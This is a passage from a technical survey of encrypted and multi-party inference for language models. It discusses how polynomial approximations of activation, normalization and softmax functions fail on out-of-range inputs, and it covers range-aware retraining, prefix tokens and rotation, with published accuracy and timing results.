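A fourth application would turn 20,041 into about 50 million. The quadratic returns its own input at about 0.76 and 5.24. Starting values between −7.24 and 5.24 drift toward 0.76, while values outside this range grow without bound. Once a value is large, each application roughly doubles its number of digits. A polynomial of degree $d$ multiplies the number of digits by about $d$, so the steep growth of high-degree polynomials outside their interval compounds from layer to layer.

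The weights between layers change which starting values are safe. If each layer also doubles its output, no starting value is safe, and even 0 grows to about 1,900 after eight layers. This growth may not matter in a shallow network, so an approximation that works there can fail in a deep one.

An approximation with the correct tails avoids this problem. *EncFormer* (2026) uses a version of GELU from an earlier system, BOLT, that returns $x$ above 2.7, 0 below −2.7 and the value of a fourth-degree polynomial in between. An input of 20 stays 20 through any number of layers. This approach needs comparisons, so it suits MPC better than CKKS.

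### When normalization stops the growth

An exact RMSNorm before each block stops this runaway growth. Suppose an out-of-range function has left 20,000 in one coordinate of a token's vector, and the other 4,095 coordinates have magnitude 0.5. RMSNorm turns the large value into 64 and the others into about 0.0016, so the next block receives inputs of normal size. Without the error, the other coordinates would have had magnitude 1 after RMSNorm. The token has lost nearly all its other information, and the residual stream carries the 20,000 on to later layers.

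In hardware-fault experiments, *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) flipped high-order bits in the results of matrix multiplications in OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, but kept the normalization and activation functions exact. Errors were most harmful in the outputs of the attention block's final matrix and the feed-forward block's down matrix, both of which feed into the residual stream. The paper attributes this to the normalization that follows, where one large error acts like a new outlier and distorts every other coordinate. In OPT-1.3B, the attention block's final matrix tolerated many small errors but not a few large ones.

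An approximated RMSNorm may not stop the growth. The token with 20,000 in one coordinate has a mean square of about 97,700. If a saturating table for the inverse square root ends at 1,476 (the earlier 1,230 plus a 20% margin), the normalized vector comes out about eight times too long. A SwiGLU block roughly squares its input, so its output is about 66 times too large even if SiLU is computed exactly. Adding this output to the residual stream can raise the mean square at the next normalization further. The saturated table does not compensate for this, so the error can grow again in each layer.

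With Newton-Raphson iteration or a polynomial instead of a table, the result can be wildly wrong at the first out-of-range normalization.

### How attention passes an error to other tokens

Attention is the only part of the model's own computation that passes an error to other tokens. If only the value vector of token $s$ is wrong, the output of a head at a later token $t$ changes by

$$\hat y_t - y_t = a_{ts}\,(\hat v_s - v_s),$$

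where $a_{ts}$ is the attention that $t$ pays to $s$. If that weight is 2%, the later token receives only 2% of the error.

Normalization errors are worse because they also change the attention weights. Suppose token $s$ has a score of 3 and 999 other tokens have a score of 0, which gives $s$ about 2% of the attention. If the normalized vector of $s$ is eight times too long, its key is also eight times too long, and the score becomes 24. Softmax then gives $s$ almost all the attention, and the head's output at token $t$ is essentially the faulty value vector of $s$. The new score may also fall outside the interval on which the exponential is approximated, and then softmax fails too.

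An error at one token can affect only that token and the ones after it, so the first token is the worst place for an error. In many models, the massive activations also occur at the first token.

The damage continues while the model writes its answer. Models store the prompt's keys and values in a key-value cache and reuse them for every new token, so one faulty entry can affect the whole reply. Xie and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, errors made during prompt processing consistently did more harm than errors made during generation.

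The evidence on which layers are most sensitive to errors is mixed. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. On a test of science questions, Phi-3.5-mini scored 85.2% without faults, 81.3–82.2% with a fault in one of the first 29 layers and 80.2–80.4% with a fault in one of the last three. They conclude that later layers partly correct errors from earlier ones. Xie and colleagues found that early layers were somewhat more vulnerable. The results may differ because, within the prompt, Huang and colleagues disturbed only the last token, so no other prompt token could pick up the error, whereas Xie and colleagues injected errors across the whole prompt.

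Encryption gives errors another way to spread between tokens. CKKS stores the thousands of values packed into one ciphertext as the coefficients of a polynomial, and every coefficient depends on all the values. According to *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, a coefficient that exceeds half the ciphertext's modulus wraps around and corrupts the message. One exploding value can therefore destroy all the values packed with it, including those of earlier tokens, which the error could not reach through attention.

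### Escaping activations in image networks

Most experiments with out-of-range inputs use small image classifiers. AboulAtta, Ossadnik and Ahmadi (2019), in *Stabilizing Inputs to Approximated Nonlinear Functions for Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, trained SqueezeNet, a network with 18 nonlinear functions, to sort images into ten classes. An added layer rescaled the inputs of each function to roughly $[-3, 3]$. After training, they replaced the functions, all ELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), with polynomials fitted either to that range or to $[-1, 1]$. With exact ELU, the network's accuracy was 78.10%.

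| Degree | Fitted to $[-3, 3]$ | Fitted to $[-1, 1]$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.42% | 73.30% |
| 3 | 74.98% | 28.17% |
| 4 | 77.11% | 21.22% |
| 5 | 77.79% | 9.99% |
| 6 | 77.88% | 10.56% |

A higher degree helped only when the interval covered the inputs, and otherwise it ruined the network. Random guessing would score 10%. At degree 2, the narrow fit did better because it is more accurate near zero and grows slowly outside its interval. In the layer that AboulAtta and colleagues examined, about 63% of inputs fell within $[-1, 1]$, so over a third were out of range, which is far more than the share of outliers in a language model.

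Garimella, Jha and Reagen (2021), in *Sisyphus*, named the problem "escaping activations". They replaced every ReLU in trained image networks with a polynomial, searching automatically for the best degree (2 to 9) and interval. A five-layer network's accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 99.32% to 99.14%. On a ten-class image test, the deeper VGG16 fell from 92.78% to 13.31%. Many of its values overflowed and became NaN, which they counted as wrong answers. Accuracy was still 87.57% on the images that did not overflow, so the failure was concentrated in particular inputs. Depth was not the only factor, since ResNet32, which is deeper than VGG16, fell only from 91.72% to 90.48%.

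Garimella and colleagues also trained networks with $x^2$ in place of ReLU, rescaling each layer's inputs by their minimum and maximum. Training was stable, but at test time the networks used stored averages of these values, and activations went out of range again. When the team computed the true minimum and maximum for each input, the activations stayed close to those of the ReLU network. Calibrating a language model relies on stored ranges in the same way.

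At low precision, a polynomial can diverge even within the range it was built for. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023) points out that fixed-point rounding can turn the polynomial's smallest coefficients into zero, so the remaining terms no longer balance.

*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* measured how often ordinary inputs push activations out of their calibrated ranges. When a network was calibrated on one collection of handwritten digits, 5.18% of the images in another collection pushed at least one activation out of range. In the larger of two classifiers for colour photographs, none of the new test images did. But a search for small rotations and faint noise that would cause an overflow succeeded for 46.7% of the images. The absence of overflows on ordinary test data is therefore weak evidence that unusual inputs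 won't cause them.

### Out-of-range inputs in language models

Published ranges have proved too narrow for at least one language model. *MOAI* (2026) describes an encrypted version of BERT-base, a small text classifier. An earlier system, NEXUS, supports GELU inputs from −8 to 8, but the MOAI experiments needed a range of −20 to 10. *MOAI* adjusted the range and does not report how the narrower one would have affected the model's answers.

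*SecFormer* (2024) gives indirect evidence from BERT-large, a larger model. With accurate functions, the model's average score over five language tasks was 82.1. With a quadratic GELU and a quadratic softmax, the average fell to 36.7, and two of the tasks scored 0. Restoring an accurate GELU while keeping the quadratic softmax brought the average back to 79.6. Neither approximated version had gone through distillation, which trains a modified model to imitate the original. These results point to the quadratic GELU as the main cause of the drop. However, this approximation is also inaccurate for ordinary inputs, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss came from large inputs.

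No published test appears to have deliberately pushed inputs out of range in an approximated large language model and followed the error through its layers. The experiments on image networks are the closest in design, but those networks lack attention and RMSNorm. The hardware-fault experiments used language models, but with exact nonlinear functions.

Random noise does not imitate the errors that outliers cause. Fan and colleagues drew each error independently from a fixed range centred on zero. The error from an out-of-range outlier has no such limit and tends to recur at the same token in layer after layer. The massive activations of Llama-2-7B reach most of its normalization steps, so intervals that are too short could fail repeatedly on the same text.

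Averages over random trials can also hide rare catastrophic failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, and found that a few trials failed catastrophically. It traced such failures to weights that multiply one particular activation, which reached about 6 while its neighbours stayed within about ±0.2. An error in one of these weights therefore changed the output at least 30 times as much as the same error in a weight that multiplies a neighbouring activation.

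## Models retrained to keep inputs inside the interval

Engineers can retrain a model so that the inputs of its nonlinear functions fit a narrow interval, instead of widening the interval to fit the inputs. Range-aware training does this by adding to the training loss a penalty that grows when these inputs get large. Researchers also replace the activation function, the normalization or softmax with something easier to approximate, and train the model to work with the replacement.

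### Why polynomial activations make training unstable

The slope of ReLU is 0 or 1, and GELU's is never much above 1, so neither enlarges a gradient by much. But the output and slope of a polynomial of degree 2 or more both grow without bound. The quadratic that MPCFormer uses in place of GELU has a slope of $0.25x + 0.25$, which is 5.25 at an input of 20. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by this slope at every layer, so one large activation can cause a large weight update, which makes the next activations larger still.

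*Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* traces such a failure in a three-layer image network that used a degree-4 polynomial fitted to ReLU on $[-5, 5]$. Three training steps before the failure, some inputs were already outside the interval, but the outputs still resembled those of ReLU. One step later, a single value in the first layer moved much further outside it, and the last activation reached about −2,000. The gradient from that value soon turned the weights into NaN. The failure took about three passes through the training data.

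Depth makes the problem worse. Xie, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ULD-Net*, consider a network in which each polynomial layer follows a normalization layer with stored statistics. If the variance of one input is $r$ times the stored value, its variance after the first normalization is $r$ instead of 1, and every further pair of layers changes it to roughly

$$v_{i+1} \approx c\,v_i^{\,d},$$

where $d$ is the polynomial's degree and $c$ depends on its coefficients. For plain squaring, $c = 1$, so a variance only 10% too large grows to $1.1^{1024}$, or about $10^{42}$, after ten layers. ULD-Net therefore normalizes each input by its own mean and variance. The calculation also fits the image networks of Garimella and colleagues, whose activations escaped with stored ranges but not with ranges computed afresh for each input.

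Normalization is an old remedy for large inputs. *SoK* (2021), a survey of encrypted deep learning, describes how Chabanne and colleagues placed batch normalization before polynomial activations, which makes large inputs less likely. Batch normalization rescales values using averages over many training examples. These averages are constants once training ends, so the step takes little computation under encryption, but the calculation gives reason to be wary of normalization that relies on stored averages.

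*Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports training polynomial image networks just under 200 layers deep by limiting the size of each block's contribution, adding skip connections and choosing carefully where to normalize. Training still needed smaller batches and careful initialization.

### Penalties on the input range

Baruch, Drucker and colleagues (2023), in *Training Large Scale Polynomial CNNs for E2E Inference over Homomorphic Encryption*, introduced the range loss for image networks:

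$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + w\,\Big\lVert\big(\lVert x^1\rVert_\infty,\dots,\lVert x^L\rVert_\infty\big)\Big\rVert_q .$$

Here $x^i$ is the vector of inputs to the $i$-th nonlinear layer, $\lVert x^i\rVert_\infty$ is the largest magnitude among them, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $q = 1$ the penalty sums the layers' maxima, and with $q = \infty$ it uses only the largest of them.

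Baruch and colleagues fine-tune a trained network with the penalty until the inputs occupy a small range. They then measure each layer's range on held-out training images, fit one polynomial per layer, and fine-tune again to recover lost accuracy. This produced low-degree polynomial versions of networks as deep as ResNet-152 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

The range loss pulls the largest input toward zero even when it is already in range. PILLAR, the training method in *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions*, uses a penalty that is tiny inside the interval and steep outside it:

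$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{x}\Big(\frac{x}{\lambda}\Big)^{\gamma}.$$

The sum runs over the inputs to the $K$ activation layers, averaged within each layer. $\gamma$ is an even number, 10 by default. If $\lambda = 5$, an input of 4 adds 0.11 to the sum, an input of 6 adds 6.2 and an input of 10 adds 1,024.

Such a steep penalty can become infinite early in training, so PILLAR raises $\beta$ and $\gamma$ gradually over the first four passes through the data. It also clips inputs to the polynomial's interval during training and removes the clipping afterwards, when the network should no longer need it. Setting $\lambda$ below the end of the polynomial's interval leaves a margin for error. The strength $\beta$ needs tuning, because a weak penalty lets inputs leave the interval and a strong one lowers accuracy.

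With PILLAR, ResNet-18 scored 93.4% on a ten-class image test, against 94.7% with ReLU. ResNet-50 scored 77.7% on ImageNet, against 80.8%. VGG16 dropped the most, from 70.9% to 66.3% on a 100-class test.

### From image networks to transformers

In *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption*, Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues (2023) found that their language models failed to converge with batch normalization. They had to keep LayerNorm, which divides by the square root of each vector's variance, and approximate the inverse square root. In trained models this variance ranged from 1 to $10^9$, so they added a second penalty, the largest variance in each batch, summed over all normalization layers.

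This penalty acts directly on outliers, since the largest variance belongs to the vector with the most extreme values. In the model whose ranges were plotted, the penalty cut the maximum variance from 3,300 to 300, and the range loss cut the activation inputs from about 70 to 20. If the smallest variance is 1, a Legendre series that approximates the inverse square root with an error of $2^{-12}$ needs degree 238 when the maximum variance is 3,300 and degree 71 when it is 300. In CKKS, the lower degree reduces the number of sequential multiplications only from eight to seven, but it saves many multiplications in total.

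They also replaced softmax with a function applied to each score separately, such as GELU, and divided the result by the square root of the text length. Without the division, the weights exploded early in training. Polynomials in this role were unstable from the start, so they trained with ordinary functions first and converted them at the end. Perplexity on WikiText-103 rose at each stage:

| Parameters | Original | New attention | After range training | After polynomial replacement |
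|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53.3 million | 18.98 | 19.07 | 19.15 | 19.89 |
| 95.8 million | 16.89 | 16.98 | 17.15 | 18.91 |

Range training itself did little harm. More than 80% of the loss came from the final replacement, and it was more than twice as large in the 12-layer model as in the 6-layer one. Zimerman and colleagues think more accurate polynomials could recover most of it.

### Replacements for softmax

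Much of the same group then developed PowerSoftmax, which first appeared in 2024. Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2026), in *PowerSoftmax*, report that they could not train 32-layer models with the earlier attention, possibly because its weights do not sum to 1. PowerSoftmax restores that property by replacing the exponential with an even power $p$:

$$\mathrm{PowerSoftmax}(x)_j = \frac{x_j^{\,p}}{\sum_i x_i^{\,p}}.$$

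For scores of 2, 1 and −2, softmax gives weights of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. PowerSoftmax with $p = 4$ gives 0.48, 0.03 and 0.48 because an even power removes the sign, so the model has to learn to avoid large negative scores.

The only function left to approximate is the reciprocal of the sum. Early in training, the model divides the scores by their largest magnitude to prevent overflow, until a range penalty on the scores makes that step unnecessary. Adding a constant such as 0.001 to the denominator keeps it away from zero, and using the mean instead of the sum stops its range from growing with text length. Raising scores to a power still magnifies an overshoot, so with $p = 4$, a dominant score 20% above its calibrated maximum roughly doubles the denominator.

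The largest PowerSoftmax model has 1.4 billion parameters and 32 layers. It is a version of Pythia, an open model family, with polynomials in place of all nonlinear functions. Its accuracy with no examples in the prompt and with five was:

| Test | Original, none | Polynomial, none | Original, five | Polynomial, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 61.0% | 60.7% | 56.8% | 48.7% |
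| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 72.0% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 72.0% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 61.7% | 60.2% | 63.3% | 61.3% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 86.5% | 87.3% | 92.6% | 90.7% |

Most differences are small, but the eight-point drop on LAMBADA with five examples suggests that the new attention can change how a model uses its prompt. The encrypted test used only a 70-million-parameter model and 100 samples. The top prediction under encryption matched the unencrypted one in 99% of cases.

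Gaussian-kernel attention removes the division as well. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, compute the weight between query $q$ and key $k$ as

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert q-k\rVert^2}{2\sqrt n}\Big),$$

where $n$ is the width of the vectors. The exponent can never be positive, so the program does not need to find a maximum. It has no lower limit, though. Rho and colleagues use the same kind of formula for the exponential as CrypTen, which fails for strongly negative inputs. A query and key that are very far apart could therefore receive an enormous weight instead of almost none.

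Averaged over six language tasks, a two-layer BERT-style model scored 0.710 with the Gaussian kernel and 0.707 with softmax, so replacing softmax did no visible harm at this model size. The score fell to 0.662 when fine-tuning was also done under encryption and restricted to a small set of added weights. Under encryption, the kernel took 1.44 seconds and softmax took 8.99.

Sigmoid attention adds a constant that depends on the text length to each attention score, then passes the result through a sigmoid. *ENSI* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a substitute that needs no retraining. But adding 5 to every score leaves softmax unchanged, so a model trained with softmax has no reason to keep its scores at any particular level. The same shift multiplies small sigmoid weights by up to 148.

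He and colleagues tested BitNet b1.58-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Accuracy fell from 72.12% to 71.26% on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, and from 56.57% to 55.08% on SST, a test of sentiment. On PIQA it fell from 71.65% to 65.89%. PIQA offers two answers per question, so the model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The test changed several functions at once, so the share of the loss due to sigmoid attention is unknown.

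### Polynomial normalization and learned activations

ULD-Net replaces the normalization too. Its PolyNorm layer uses a quadratic $g$ instead of the inverse square root:

$$\mathrm{PolyNorm}(x) = (x - \bar x)\; g(\mu v)\,\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{\overline{\mathrm{Var}}}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\overline{\mathrm{Var}}}.$$

$\bar x$ is the mean of the input, $\overline{\mathrm{Var}}$ is the average variance seen in training, and $\mu$ is a constant set to 2. The quadratic matches $1/\sqrt{x}$ in value and slope at $v = 1$, the typical case. Xie and colleagues prove that the output variance is at most 1 for every $v$ up to 4 with their settings. Two penalties during training discourage large values of $v$ and pull $v$ toward 1.

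Beyond that range the layer stops normalizing. An input with ten times the average variance comes out with a variance of about 106 instead of 1. The layer would fail badly on the outliers of Llama-2-7B. If one token in a 1,000-token text had a mean square of 1,230 and the rest had 0.25, $v$ would be about 830 for the outlier token, and its normalized vector would be about 1.6 million times too long. A language model would have to learn from the start of training to work without such outliers.

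For images, ULD-Net computes one variance over all patches. A language model that predicts the next token cannot compute one variance over a whole text, because later tokens would then influence earlier ones.

On ImageNet, the retrained models score about the same as their originals. A ViT-Small, a transformer for images, scored 76.7% against 76.5% for the original, and a ViT-Base scored 75.2% against 75.3%. Both retrained versions use cubic activations and linear attention without softmax. A ResNet-18 with quadratic activations matched its original at 69.8%, whereas an earlier approach needed polynomials of total degree 6,075. The largest of the retrained models has about 86 million parameters.

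Training can also choose the polynomial. *AutoPoly-HE* (Elkhatib, Hasan et al., 2026) starts each activation as the identity function and learns its coefficients together with a clipping limit $T$. It trains a version for each degree from 2 to 6 and chooses the one with the best balance of accuracy and computation. ViT-B/16 reached 94.8% on the ten-class image test and 86.1% on the 100-class test, where ResNet-50 reached 67.0%. The results table has no column for the original activation functions, so it is unclear how much accuracy the polynomials lose.

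The clipping limit matters because a learned quadratic, like any other, diverges for inputs far from zero. The quadratic chosen for the smallest transformer on the ten-class test, $0.1862x^2 + 0.425x + 0.0386$, returns 66 for an input of −20. Clipping needs a comparison, which CKKS lacks, and *AutoPoly-HE* does not explain how an encrypted program would clip values. In its encrypted tests of transformers, only the final classification step is encrypted, and the rest of the model runs unencrypted.

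### Retraining compared with leaving the model unchanged

Retraining reduces the number of sequential multiplications each function needs. ULD-Net's normalization needs three, while the degree-251 polynomials that Fan and colleagues fitted to the unchanged Llama-3-8B need eight. But someone with access to the model's weights and suitable data has to do the retraining, and repeat it for each new version.

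PowerSoftmax and softmax attention have the same trainable weights, so Zimerman and colleagues can convert a trained model with less training than starting from scratch would take. They converted RoBERTa, an older text classifier, and its accuracy on three tasks fell by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The converted model is still a different model, so an engineer has to repeat the original model's evaluations. A small average drop in performance can hide a large drop on one task, as happened with LAMBADA.

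None of these experiments covers a language model of current size. The largest model with a range penalty has 1.4 billion parameters, and its developers have not fully evaluated how well it generates text. Fan and colleagues' unchanged model has 8 billion parameters, and engineers can also shrink input ranges without retraining, for example with prefix tokens. Range penalties may also be hard to scale up because ordinary large models depend on their outliers. Capping the residual stream can make their training diverge, and a strong penalty could have a similar effect.

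### Why new text can still leave the interval

A penalty changes the weights only in response to training inputs. It makes large activations rarer but does not bound them. PILLAR also clips activations during training, but not when users run the model. Baruch and colleagues choose their intervals at a set confidence level from held-back training images, so they accept that some inputs will fall outside.

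ULD-Net gives a rough idea of how often this happens. During training on ImageNet, the variance exceeded three times its average about 0.03% of the time and five times its average less than 0.001% of the time. At 20 normalization steps per image, a million images could still produce up to 200 cases above five times the average. These rates apply to inputs like the training images, and images from a different collection can go out of range far more often, as in the handwritten-digit experiment described earlier.

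For text, it is unknown how often values fall outside the interval. In 2023, Zimerman and colleagues left the question of how their polynomial transformers behave on unfamiliar inputs to future work. *Cerium* (2025), which describes encrypted inference at the scale of Llama-3-8B, still listed the robustness of polynomial approximations to unfamiliar and adversarial inputs as an open problem.

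## Encrypted and multi-party inference: shrinking the input ranges of Llama models

Two methods from quantization can also narrow a trained model's input ranges without retraining. Prefix tokens confine the massive activations to a fixed text that contains no private data, and rotation spreads large coordinates over many smaller ones. Three systems published in 2026 use one or both methods to run language models under CKKS or MPC.

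### Prefix tokens

In Llama-2-7B, massive activations occur at the first token and at the first period or line break. A server can therefore put a short fixed text containing such tokens before every prompt, so that the outliers occur inside this prefix. Because the prefix contains no user data, the server can process it in ordinary arithmetic, with an exact RMSNorm.

Attention is the only step in which one token receives information from another, so the user's tokens need only the keys and values of the prefix tokens. The server computes them once, caches them and reuses them for every prompt. For a prefix of eight tokens in Llama-2-7B, the cache holds about two million numbers. These come from normalized vectors, so the prefix tokens' residual stream values in the thousands never enter the encrypted computation.

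Prefix tokens avoid the damage that clipping or deleting outliers causes, because the massive activations keep their size and the prefix tokens remain attention sinks for the user's tokens.

The method needs outliers to occur on predictable tokens, but in Llama-2-70B and Falcon-7B they also occur on various ordinary words. A short prefix cannot contain every such word. None of the three teams tested these models.

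### Rotation

As an example of rotation, take the vector $[0.3, -0.2, 0.1, 9.7]$ and the 4-by-4 Hadamard matrix divided by 2:

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\-0.2\\0.1\\9.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4.95\\-4.55\\-4.85\\5.05\end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest magnitude falls from 9.7 to 5.05, and the sum of squares stays at 94.23. No rotation can bring the maximum below 4.85, which is the vector's length divided by $\sqrt4$. The starting vector comes from the slides of a 2026 talk by Park and colleagues, which show $[2.1, 2.5, 1.8, 2.4]$ as the rotated result. That vector is less than half as long as the original, so it can only be a rough illustration.

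Engineers rotate the weight matrices to match before deployment, so the encrypted program needs no extra steps. Every attention score, SiLU input and mean square stays the same, so the approximation intervals of all three functions remain as wide as before. Rotation does help with bootstrapping, which handles each number in a vector separately and loses precision when any of them is large.

### Llama-2-7B under CKKS

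Park and colleagues applied both methods to Llama-2-7B and recorded the largest input to each nonlinear function:

| Function | Unmodified model | With prefix tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 2,244 | 7.65 | 99.7% |
| SiLU | 23.0 | 10.8 | 53% |
| Softmax | 39.2 | 32.8 | 16% |

RMSNorm benefits most because it is the only function that takes the residual stream directly as input. If the other coordinates have magnitude 0.5, shrinking the outlier to 7.65 lowers the mean square from 1,230 to 0.26, close to the 0.25 it would be without an outlier.

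Rotation shrinks the values that the blocks add to the residual stream. The largest output of the feed-forward block's down matrix was 311 in the unmodified model, 12.1 with prefix tokens, 14.9 with rotation and 1.9 with both. Bootstrapping loses about 8.3 bits of precision with a bound of 311 and 0.9 bits with a bound of 1.9. Rotation accounted for nearly all of the reduction at the output of the attention block, where the maximum fell from 10.1 to 9.9 with prefix tokens alone and to 1.1 with both methods.

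After prefixing, Park and colleagues multiply the RMSNorm inputs of each layer by a constant and fit a polynomial on the interval from $1/\sqrt{30}$ to $\sqrt{30}$, whose upper end is 30 times its lower end. With the Legendre series described earlier and a relative error of $2^{-12}$, the polynomial needs degree 22 and five sequential multiplications, compared with degree 291 and nine sequential multiplications for the unmodified model.

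They fit SiLU on $[-16, 16]$ or $[-24, 24]$, although the largest input they saw was 10.8. The interval depends on the layer, and also on the coordinate because some coordinates are usually larger than others. For bootstrapping, they use the sample maxima without a margin.

Bootstrapping loses only about 1.2 extra bits when an input is 50% above its bound. The degree-22 series would return about 19 instead of 0.41 for an input just 10% above the upper end of its range, and about 100 million instead of 0.35 for an input 50% above it.

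Softmax still needs a wide interval, and Park and colleagues handle it with a method that Wonhee Cho and colleagues introduced in 2024. The method uses the identity

$$\mathrm{softmax}(2x)_i = \frac{\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i^2}{\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}(x)_j^2}.$$

The program divides the scores by $2^k$, computes softmax on the smaller numbers, and then squares and rescales the weights $k$ times. According to the slides, the encrypted softmax covers scores from −96 to 0. With $k = 2$, the inputs to the exponential lie between −24 and 0, and a polynomial of degree 15 is enough. Park and colleagues chose these settings from the measured ranges. Their softmax uses 8 multiplications in sequence, down from 13 in the original design.

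Computing the rescaling factor requires a degree-128 polynomial approximation of the inverse square root, but each row of scores needs only one factor. The program computes these factors in a separate, much smaller set of ciphertexts. Any bootstrapping inside softmax happens there, so the ciphertexts that hold all the scores need none.

The system accepts prompts of up to 4,096 tokens but encrypts only the last 128. The server processes the earlier tokens unencrypted, on the assumption that they contain only non-private text, such as public documents. Park and colleagues estimate that the encrypted part takes 85 seconds to produce the first output token and 33 seconds for each later one on eight Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards. They timed a single layer, at 2.66 and 1.03 seconds, and multiplied by 32. The estimates exclude the step that picks a token from the final scores.

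Their talk gives newer figures of 15 seconds for the first token and 1 second for each later one, on eight RTX 5090 cards. Newer cards alone are unlikely to explain the 33-fold speedup, and the slides do not show how much of it came from each source.

The quality results come from the simulator described earlier, not from encrypted runs. The ranges and perplexities come from models that Park and colleagues tuned the system for, so they do not show how often unfamiliar text would produce values outside the intervals.

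### SOAL: two-party inference with a prefix

Zhao and Fang built SOAL, an MPC system in which the user holds the prompt and the model provider holds the weights. A trusted third party, the dealer, sends both of them random numbers in advance to speed up later steps. The protocol assumes that both parties follow the rules but may try to learn each other's data from the messages they receive.

To find the tokens that cause outliers, Zhao and Fang ran each model on 128 texts and recorded the largest value entering the normalization layers for each token in the vocabulary. They added a token to the prefix if its maximum was more than eight times the median of the other tokens' maxima. The search takes a few minutes on unencrypted text. It produced a prefix of eight tokens for Llama-2-7B and four each for GPT-2 and Mixtral 8x7B. Many of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens appear rarely or never in 128 texts,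 so the search could miss a rare token that causes outliers.

#### Normalization in two steps

With the outliers gone, the inputs of each normalization layer cluster around one value, but this value differs greatly between layers, from about $10^{-5}$ to 10. Zhao and Fang multiply each layer's vectors by a secret constant $\varphi$ that moves the cluster close to 1. The constant cancels in the division:

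$$\frac{\varphi x_i}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j(\varphi x_j)^2}} = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j x_j^2}}.$$

For example, in a layer where the typical mean square is 0.0001, multiplying the inputs by 100 brings it to 1. A cubic polynomial then gives a starting guess for the inverse square root, and two Newton-Raphson steps refine it. The CrypTen baseline, which has to cover the full range from one fixed guess, takes eleven steps.

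#### Shortcuts for SiLU and softmax

For SiLU, SOAL splits the exponent inside the sigmoid into an integer part and a fraction. A small lookup table is enough for the integer part because the prefix has narrowed the input range. The division that follows has a denominator between 1 and 2.5, so it needs only a quadratic initial guess and one Newton-Raphson step.

The largest saving comes from softmax. Finding the exact maximum of 512 scores takes 511 comparisons, and comparisons are the slow part of MPC. After prefixing, more than 90% of the maxima in Llama-2-7B fell on one of four positions: the begin-of-text token in the prefix, the first token, the current token and the one before it. SOAL takes the maximum over only these four, which needs three comparisons however long the text is.

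If the true maximum is elsewhere, some scores stay positive after the subtraction. For example, if the true maximum is 3 higher than the value subtracted, its exponential is about 20 instead of 1. Softmax still gives the right weights because the shift cancels in the division. SOAL's exponential accepts small positive inputs to handle these cases, and Zhao and Fang found that the missed maxima were only slightly larger than the ones SOAL used.

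#### Speed and quality

Zhao and Fang measured the time to produce one token from a 512-token prompt, using two Nvidia A100 cards and averaging over five runs. The times for Llama-2-7B were:

| Step | CrypTen | SOAL | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 200.0 s | 26.6 s | 7.5 |
| Normalization | 27.9 s | 14.9 s | 1.9 |
| SiLU | 87.3 s | 37.1 s | 2.4 |
| Everything else | 113.8 s | 115.0 s | 1.0 |
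| Total | 429.0 s | 193.6 s | 2.2 |

The second-to-last row is the total minus the three functions, and is mostly matrix multiplication. This remaining work now takes about 60% of the time, so narrower input ranges can speed up the system only a little more. GPT-2's time fell from 48.9 to 23.3 seconds and Mixtral's from 1,104 to 668. Zhao and Fang report a softmax speedup of more than 5 times in the abstract and more than 3 times in the main text, but the speedups calculated from the measured times are 4.5 for GPT-2, 7.5 for Llama-2-7B and 6.1 for Mixtral.

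The normalization result depends on the baseline, because CrypTen's three-step default would be faster but covers too narrow a range for these models. Normalization traffic also grew from 12.3 to 16.0 GB, probably because the scaling and the cubic add multiplications, but total traffic fell from 702 to 261 GB.

The same ideas helped with a different kind of MPC called function secret sharing, in which the dealer sends large precomputed keys before each run. For a 1,024-token prompt to GPT-2, the time fell from 25.1 to 18.5 seconds and the keys shrank from 256 to 165 GB.

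Perplexity rose slightly in all three models:

| Model | WikiText-2, original | WikiText-2, SOAL | C4, original | C4, SOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 36.25 | 37.50 | 33.75 | 34.75 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.55 | 5.58 | 6.13 | 6.23 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.41 | 6.55 | 3.84 | 3.93 |

On five question-answering tests, the accuracy of Llama-2-7B changed by at most 0.6 points, rising on some tests and falling on others. Zhao and Fang say the losses are small because SOAL adds a few tokens to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. This explains the effect of the prefix but not the effect of the approximated functions.

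### Themis: a fully encrypted prompt for Llama-3-8B

Fan and colleagues' system, Themis, runs all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on a fully encrypted 128-token prompt. They rotate the weights before calibrating each layer's intervals with their safety factor of 1.2. They credit Park and colleagues with bringing prefix tokens to encrypted inference, but they describe using only rotation to prepare their own model.

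The table gives the average polynomial degree per layer, first with an error limit of $2^{-12}$ for every function and then with the looser limits found by adding artificial errors.

| Function | Limit of $2^{-12}$ | Looser limits |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before attention | 251 | 249 |
| RMSNorm before the feed-forward block | 214 | 211 |
| SiLU | 64 | 23 |
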